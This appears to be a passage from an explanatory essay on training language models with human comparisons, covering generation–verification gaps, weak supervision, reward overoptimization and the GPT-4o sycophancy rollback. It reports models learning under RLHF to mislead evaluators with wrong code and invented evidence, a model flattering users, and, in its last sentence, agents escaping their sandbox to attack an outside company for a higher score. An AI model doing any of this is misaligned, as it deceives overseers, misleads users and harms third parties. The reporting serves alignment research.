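independent ones. With 15 experts and a correlation of 0.54, that is 1.8. The study is exploratory and small, and predicting what thousands of visitors will do is harder than deciding which answer one likes. But when labelers judge medical advice or code, where taste isn't the standard, their agreement could mislead in the same way.

Other studies measured only agreement, which fell on harder material. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts classifying texts agreed 93% of the time when language models also classified the texts alike, but 60% of the time when the models disagreed. Crowd workers agreed less than experts on the easy texts, so expertise clearly helped there, but the crowd workers' agreement didn't drop in the same way on the hard texts.

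Agreement also depends on what people have to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 on a quality called Soothe and 0.40 on one called Endorse. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators gave the same label to only about a quarter of the items.

Careful judging is tiring. Annotators who compared long answers about code for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) called the work "exhaustive", and several admitted to skimming and relying on rules of thumb. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten experts who tried a system that answers scholarly questions set out to check its citations, though some of the others came across wrong citations by accident.

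These results don't refute premise 1, because it compares how well people judge with how well they write. Experts who classify hard texts inconsistently might do even worse at writing equally difficult ones. The studies didn't measure their writing, so there is still little data on how often people correctly judge answers they couldn't have written.

### The gain from a model's own verdicts

The same comparison is easier to make with models, which can write and judge thousands of answers without getting tired. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a model's generation–verification gap as the improvement it gets from reweighting its own samples by its own verdicts. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of answers from a model $f$. A verifier $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns that score into a weight. Then

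$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f), \qquad f[w(\hat u_g)](y\mid x) \propto f(y\mid x)\,w\big(\hat u_g(x,y)\big).$$

When $g$ and $f$ are the same model, this is the gap within that model. If $w$ is $\exp(\hat u_g/\beta)$, the reweighting exactly solves the RLHF objective with the model's score as the reward. The researchers mostly used a simpler rule that keeps answers that score above a threshold and discards the rest.

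Suppose a model solves 40% of problems, and as a judge it accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 correct and 18 wrong. Accuracy among the kept answers is 64%, so the gap is 24 percentage points over the original 40%. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides those 24 points by the 60 points the model could have gained, giving 40%. If the model accepted correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, its gap would be zero.

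The gap can be positive even when a model judges less accurately than it writes. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems but gives the right verdict on only 60% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, it keeps 54 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93% among the solutions it keeps. The definition therefore requires less than the claim that judging is easier than writing.

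Song and colleagues had base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each problem and judge every one. They measured the gap between the accuracy of all a model's answers and the accuracy after filtering them by the model's own judgments. On two sets of math problems, medium and large models generally had positive gaps, but the smallest models usually had none, even though they solved some problems. When models reasoned before giving a score, which was the most reliable way of judging, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute.

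The gains were often small. In one set of results, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model gained between 2.1 and 2.5 percentage points from each of three kinds of verdict, and 3.7 points from keeping only answers that passed all three. Outside math, the gap sometimes disappeared. The table gives results for two sizes of Qwen 2.

| Task | Model size | Accuracy before filtering | Gap, in percentage points |
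|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| Factual questions | 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Only the largest models benefited from checking their own sudoku grids, perhaps because smaller ones had seen few examples of sudoku checking and couldn't reason through it. A task that is easy to check in the sense of complexity theory can still be too hard for a particular judge.

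The gap also fell almost to zero when four Qwen 1.5 models trained on the answers they had accepted to grade-school math problems. This happened within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all model sizes. The models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many attempts. Rare correct answers had disappeared from their samples, possibly because the models had rejected them when judging.

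### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

Newer models can recognize facts that they can't reliably recall, which seems to contradict the near-zero gap on factual questions. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on sentences stating them. The models learned to confirm the facts before they learned to produce them. During later training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the invented facts sooner than the ability to confirm them.

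The researchers found a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT 5.4. It was right 50% of the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from 2013. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, an average of 84%. The 50% and 84% can't be compared directly because a guess is almost never right about an exact score but is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. Rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, the 84% becomes 68%, still higher than 50%.

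The two studies also differed in whose wrong answers the models judged. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, so every wrong answer was one the model was liable to write. In the basketball test, the wrong scores came from the researchers. A model may easily reject someone else's errors but accept its own, and then its ability to reject the others wouldn't help it improve its own answers.

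Davidson and colleagues also found that the gap between recognizing and recalling a fact depends on how much a model has read about it. The gap appears for moderately common facts, because a model can do neither with facts it has hardly seen and both with very common ones. An average over all factual questions could therefore hide the gap. More reasoning didn't close it, and made OpenAI's models more likely to accept any proposed answer, true or false.

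Models can also fail at recognition. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models wrote the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well as the new. Nothing they had seen indicated that the old answer was wrong. Comparisons could supply that information because they include rejected answers.

### Models that wrote better than they judged

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that models, unlike people, can be better at writing text than at understanding it. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house. When asked about the story, GPT-4 answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

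The paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, each with a version that required writing an answer and one that required picking the right answer from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the models wrote correct answers more often than people did but picked the correct answer less often. The models were also easier to mislead than people. GPT-4 always picked the correct XSUM summary when the wrong options were off topic, but did so only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed accurate in both cases.

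These results are compatible with a positive gap in Song and colleagues' sense. The models judged worse than people who wrote no better than the models did, but the models' verdicts could still have been good enough to improve their own answers. The 2023 results supported training on comparisons made by people, who could supply judgments that the models couldn't.

That argument has become weaker, at least for some tasks. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a language model predicted the results of A/B tests with a kappa of 0.31 when it answered only the half of the cases it was most sure of, while human experts performed at chance. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of research reports written by AI systems. A language model matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time (confidence interval 54% to 80%), more often than two experts matched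 each other, and it agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. These figures measure agreement with experts, who may themselves be wrong.

Neither study repeats the 2023 test, which compared people and models at both writing and judging. The 2023 scores come from models that are now several generations old, so they are poor evidence about current ones. The newer results don't settle whether current models still judge worse than people who write equally well.

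### Combining many weak judges

Developers can benefit from judges that are individually unreliable. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined up to 33 reward models and language-model judges to pick the best of many answers to questions in math, science and other subjects. They define the generation-verification gap as the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer is correct, minus the share for which the system picks a correct one. A perfect judge reduces this gap to zero, whereas it makes the gap defined by Song and colleagues as large as it can be.

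The judges' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so a plain average gave bad judges too much influence. Weighting the judges by their accuracy did up to 11.2 points better than the plain average, but measuring accuracy normally requires known solutions to many questions. The researchers' system, Weaver, mostly avoids this requirement by inferring accuracy from how often the judges agree. If two judges make independent errors, their rate of agreement depends only on how accurate each one is and what share of the answers are correct. With enough judges, Weaver can estimate their accuracies from these rates, using known solutions for about 1% of the questions.

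Choosing among answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver picked a correct one for 87.7% of the questions on average, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. The researchers then trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined verdict, and it kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy. This fits the hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues that a judge can be much simpler than a writer, though the small judge had learned from the verdicts of far larger ones.

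Weaver's calculation assumes that the errors are independent. It could give wrong results when they aren't, as with the A/B-testing experts, who often agreed because they shared mistaken beliefs. A method that infers accuracy from agreement would have rated them highly.

### Training on a model's taste in stories

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) looked for a gap between judging and writing in creative writing, which has no answer key. They had Qwen3 models write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair and keep the overall winner. GPT-5.2, used as the independent standard, rated the chosen stories above single samples more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of samples, and the 8-billion-parameter model gained more than the 4-billion one.

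The researchers then used these judgments as a reward. In each training step, the policy wrote eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on criteria such as plot and character. A story's reward was its share of wins. When the researchers trained on a single criterion, overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell, another case of overoptimization. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the total weight.

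The trained models' win rate against their own starting models rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. For the 4-billion model, three professional annotators each judged 500 pairs and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. All three made the same choice on 70.8% of the pairs, so two annotators agreed about 81% of the time on average, more often than the labelers in OpenAI's summarization project. The trained 4-billion model still won only 40.0% of its comparisons with the untrained 8-billion model, up from 12.1% before training.

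This study also tested whether comparing outputs is a better way to judge them than scoring each one. When the judge scored each story instead of comparing pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. On a set of health questions, the same change reduced the improvement over the starting model only from 14.6% to 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, are easier to check. A judge can score those directly, whereas a story's plot is easier to judge next to another one.

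The method needed no new human labels, but it still depended on human judgment because people wrote the criteria and the models had already learned to follow instructions.

### Gaps in models and gaps in people

A gap between judging and writing ability in a model doesn't imply one in people, or vice versa. Qwen may recognize its better stories because of its pre-training data, which isn't evidence about whether a labeler judges stories better than they write them. And people may know at once which of two jokes is funnier even when the model that wrote them can't pick the funnier one.

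If people can recognize better answers than they write, developers have a reason to pay them for comparisons. Developers can improve a model with the same ability by using its own judgments, without paying for any comparisons. When both people and the model have this ability, human comparisons are worth paying for only if they add something that the model's judgments lack.

When Song and colleagues paired different models as writers and judges, a given judge brought smaller gains as the writer improved. They attribute this to the better writer's errors being harder to detect. The same may be true when people judge. If so, unaided human comparisons will become less useful as models get better, since human labelers mostly don't improve from year to year as models do.

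Song and colleagues' definition also applies to human judges, so researchers could have labelers solve some math problems with known answers, then accept or reject a model's solutions to other problems of the same difficulty. This would measure how well labelers write solutions, how much their verdicts improve the model's answers, and how long each task takes. Repeating the test with stronger models would show whether the improvement from their verdicts shrinks.

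## What happens when the judgments are unreliable

If people judge less well as answers get harder to check, training on their comparisons may stop working. But labelers who can't judge an answer well probably can't write a good one either, so a fair test has to make both the comparisons and the demonstrations unreliable. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) ran such a test in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, using tasks where they could check the results.

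### Poor demonstrations followed by poor comparisons

The researchers used a small model in place of labelers. They fine-tuned one copy on correct solutions, then used the demonstrations it wrote for new prompts, including those with mistakes. They trained a second copy to pick the better of two answers. They then trained a larger model with SFT on the demonstrations, followed by several rounds of DPO. In each round, the second copy compared the larger model's latest answers.

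The tasks were grade-school math problems, database queries, and ordinary instructions mixed with unsafe requests that the model should refuse. The small models had 2 or 7 billion parameters and the larger ones had 7 or 70 billion.

After SFT, the larger model did better on every task than the small model that had written its demonstrations. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. The larger model had learned more in pre-training, and even flawed demonstrations taught it what kind of answer to give. But it did much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations, because it had also learned to imitate the small model's errors.

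DPO then improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. The table gives accuracy on the math problems when a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. It includes two variants of DPO and the researchers' alternative, iterative label refinement.

| Training after SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
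| DPO adapted for random labeling errors | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| DPO on comparisons with the demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Ordinary DPO lost accuracy from round to round, even though each round brought new comparisons and it used only the 15% in which the judge was most confident. When it used all of them, accuracy after one round was about 32% instead of 36%. DPO improved the same model when a perfect judge with access to the correct solutions made the comparisons, so the poor judgments were a large part of the problem.

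Errors in demonstrations and errors in comparisons probably affect a model differently, because SFT trains it toward a fixed target, the demonstrations, while DPO has no fixed stopping point. For example, training Llama to prefer three headings over two led it to write 81. If a judge consistently overrates answers that contain a certain kind of mistake, DPO can make that mistake more common than it was in the answers the judge saw.

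The KL penalty should prevent this, but it also holds back useful corrections. Suppose the SFT model solves a problem 10% of the time, and the judge scores the correct answer two points above the usual wrong one. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.3$), the correct answer rises to 99%. On a second problem, the model gives a particular wrong answer only 1% of the time, but the judge overrates it by two points, and the same penalty lets it rise to 89%. A strong penalty ($\beta = 3$) keeps that wrong answer at 2%, but it also limits the correct answer on the first problem to 18%.

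These numbers are invented, but Ye and colleagues found the same conflict. With a perfect judge, weaker penalties gave better results. With the unreliable judge, DPO improved the model only within a narrow range of penalties, and those penalties were too strong for the model to unlearn much of what it had learned from the bad demonstrations.

### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

Iterative label refinement uses comparisons to edit the demonstrations instead of using them to train the policy directly. In each round, the researchers split the demonstrations in half, train a model on each half, and have each model answer the prompts from the other half, because a model trained on a demonstration would be more likely to repeat any mistake in it. The judge then compares each new answer with the existing demonstration. If the judge prefers the new answer, it replaces the demonstration,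 up to 15% of the dataset per round. Finally, the researchers train the base model from scratch on the edited dataset.

An unreliable judge can still improve a dataset by choosing when to replace demonstrations with new answers. Suppose the new answers and the demonstrations disagree on 100 problems, and each source is right on 50 of them. A judge who is right 60% of the time replaces 30 wrong demonstrations with correct answers and 20 correct demonstrations with wrong answers, so the dataset gains ten correct answers overall. Training then restarts from the base model without a KL penalty, so the new model can differ greatly from the old one.

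Refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and models. It needed the judge's comparisons, since replacing demonstrations without them made the models worse on every task. How it used them also mattered. One variant of DPO likewise had the judge compare the model's answers with the demonstrations, but its accuracy fell to 34.8%.

Refinement is a form of fine-tuning on chosen answers, so these results show that DPO used poor comparisons badly, not that comparisons become useless when judgments are poor. Ye and colleagues didn't test PPO with a separate reward model, which might have used them better or worse. Refinement also takes more computing time than ordinary SFT, because each round trains two models on half the data and one on all of it.

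### People with a minute to decide

The researchers repeated the experiment with online workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model learned from the workers' labels.

Some of the demonstrations were bad. One prompt asked for an explanation of a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The worker instead described a forest, "usually in nature", that is missing from maps. During refinement, a worker chose the model's correct explanation to replace it. A developer who avoids comparisons is therefore still exposed to unreliable labelers, because SFT on the original demonstration would have taught the model the worker's misunderstanding.

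Over two rounds, refinement improved the model more than DPO did, but DPO also helped. The results most resembled the simulations that combined poor demonstrations with a perfect judge. Ye and colleagues conclude that comparing answers to these instructions is fairly easy even in a hurry. This supports premise 1, since the workers had half as much time to compare two answers as to write one. But the support is indirect, because the researchers inferred the quality of the judgments from the training results instead of checking it directly.

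Judging may have become harder as the model improved. Workers chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, possibly because those answers had become more complex, but perhaps because they were no better than the demonstrations.

Ye and colleagues could also have tested the strong conclusion by collecting another 1,000 demonstrations and training a model on all 2,000, but they didn't include this baseline. Going by the time limits, writing the extra demonstrations would have taken 17 to 33 hours, the same as the two rounds of comparisons.

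### Approval without correctness

Training can also make answers harder to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested models before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, or ten minutes for a program, and they earned more for correct decisions.

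Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators' error rate when judging programs rose from about 31% to 46%, and they accepted nearly half of the wrong programs, up from about 30%. They had spent slightly longer on each program and written slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

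The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. On the reading task, the original model often undermined its wrong answers with contradictions or irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

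It is unclear how much of this would happen in ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages far too short. About 87% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

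Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. During training, accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the model or the prompting as well as on the missing text.

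They repeated only one of the three training setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. For the programs, they found a milder version of the same flaw, in which the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The 2024 experiment is best read as evidence of what happens when the reward depends on how convincing an answer is and hardly at all on whether it is correct. Labelers who can't check an answer may create a similar reward. If labelers and the reward model both have the facts they need, the harm should be smaller.

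Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Their probe did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Developers therefore can't assume that they will catch such answers later.

### The shape of overoptimization

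Overoptimization can occur even when labelers judge perfectly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured in detail the kind of rise and fall in quality that the 2020 summarization project had found. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of labelers and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons, then used these smaller models to select answers or to train the model that wrote them.

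If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true quality closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ have different values for the two methods. Quality rises faster at first when $a$ is larger and starts to fall sooner when $b$ is larger. It peaks at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

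For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so $d$ grows slowly with the number of samples. Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$. With 16 samples, $d$ is 1.35 and the gain is 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples. Beyond that, more samples make the chosen answer worse, and the gain falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

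Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its quality peaked at about the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

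DPO leaves out the reward model but still has the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

A KL penalty is the standard defense, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked no better than stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, true quality was no higher with the penalty than without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. A penalty can still keep a policy from going far past the point where true quality peaks, if developers know roughly where that point is.

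The formulas cover only the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labelers can prefer answers that only appear to be what they want. Because the experiments treated the large reward model's scores as the truth, they couldn't measure the harm from these labeling mistakes.

### What more comparisons can fix

Developers can also respond to overoptimization by collecting fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers and training a new reward model on them. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning becomes

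$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

The highest possible gain is then $k$ times what a single reward model allows. The gain can't keep growing with $k$ forever, and the researchers expect the formula to fail once the steps become too small. They assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, and they didn't test the prediction.

More comparisons also bring diminishing returns, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their theoretical model, answer quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in quality can't exceed

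$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and about $2pM$ of those suit the prompt. The best of that many draws from a normal distribution improves only slowly as the number grows. If $pM$ rises from 1,000 to a million, the limit set by the comparisons rises only from $3.9\sigma$ to $5.4\sigma$.

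This model assumes that comparing some answers gives no information about the quality of others, but real reward models generalize to new answers. The researchers therefore ran experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. As the number of comparisons $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the best quality that smaller reward models could achieve grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but a curve proportional to $M$ fitted far worse. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

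The pattern held even when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. The noise was most likely to reverse a label when the two answers were close in quality, so many of the wrong labels did little harm.

The judge in Ye and colleagues' simulations instead made systematic errors, such as failing at certain kinds of reasoning. The version of DPO designed for random errors didn't solve this problem, and neither did fresh comparisons, because they came from the same judge. These results fit the earlier point that random errors tend to average out over many comparisons while systematic ones don't, though the two studies differ in too many ways for the type of error to be the only explanation.

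Developers can also choose more carefully which answers people compare. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained language models to write pairs of answers on which several preference models disagreed. In small experiments with a synthetic judge, this produced more pairs on which the preference models' average prediction was wrong. Labels for such pairs should be especially useful. But the method can miss errors that all the preference models share, including errors they learned from the same mistaken labelers.

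### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It soon withdrew the update because the new version flattered users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check", according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

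A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so this isn't a case of training on comparisons alone. But OpenAI also relied on A/B tests with a small group of users when it decided to release the update, and its usual measures in such tests include ratings and side-by-side preferences. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because the A/B results were favorable. OpenAI calls its testers' informal impressions "vibe checks" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and uses them to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss.

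People are good judges of which answer they like, but the ratings rewarded praise that OpenAI didn't want. Praise can be pleasant to read even when it is bad advice. More ratings of the same kind would have measured users' immediate reactions more precisely without showing whether the answers helped them.

In an early assessment, OpenAI named several changes that may have contributed, including changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The episode therefore doesn't show how much harm the ratings did by themselves. OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is closer to what it wanted but takes longer to measure.

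### Helping the judge or replacing it

Other methods try to make the judgments more reliable. An AI system can help a labeler by criticizing an answer, writing test cases or dividing a hard question into easier ones. Two systems can also argue for opposite answers while the labeler decides between them. A 2024 study cited by Ye and colleagues found flaws in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless", so such help could be useful.

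Their simulations with a perfect judge show what ideal assistance might achieve. With that judge, DPO improved the model, and iterative label refinement raised the accuracy of the demonstrations to about the level of a model trained on correct solutions, or above it. Real assistance could fall far short. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of assisted judging hadn't tested their methods on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones labelers most need help with. An AI critic can also make a mistake that the labeler doesn't notice, and the reward model would then learn that mistake from the labels.

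Where a program can check the answer, developers may not need a human judge. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actual correctness, the answers became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. On coding problems, an answer counted as correct only if it passed every available test, an average of 34 per problem.

However, the reward that produced the misleading programs was also an automatic check. It required a program to pass only the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written about two simple tests per program. An automatic check is therefore useful only if it is hard to pass without solving the problem. Formenti and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI agents had an incentive to exploit a score even though people weren't doing the scoring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents seeking a high score in an internal evaluation broke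 out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
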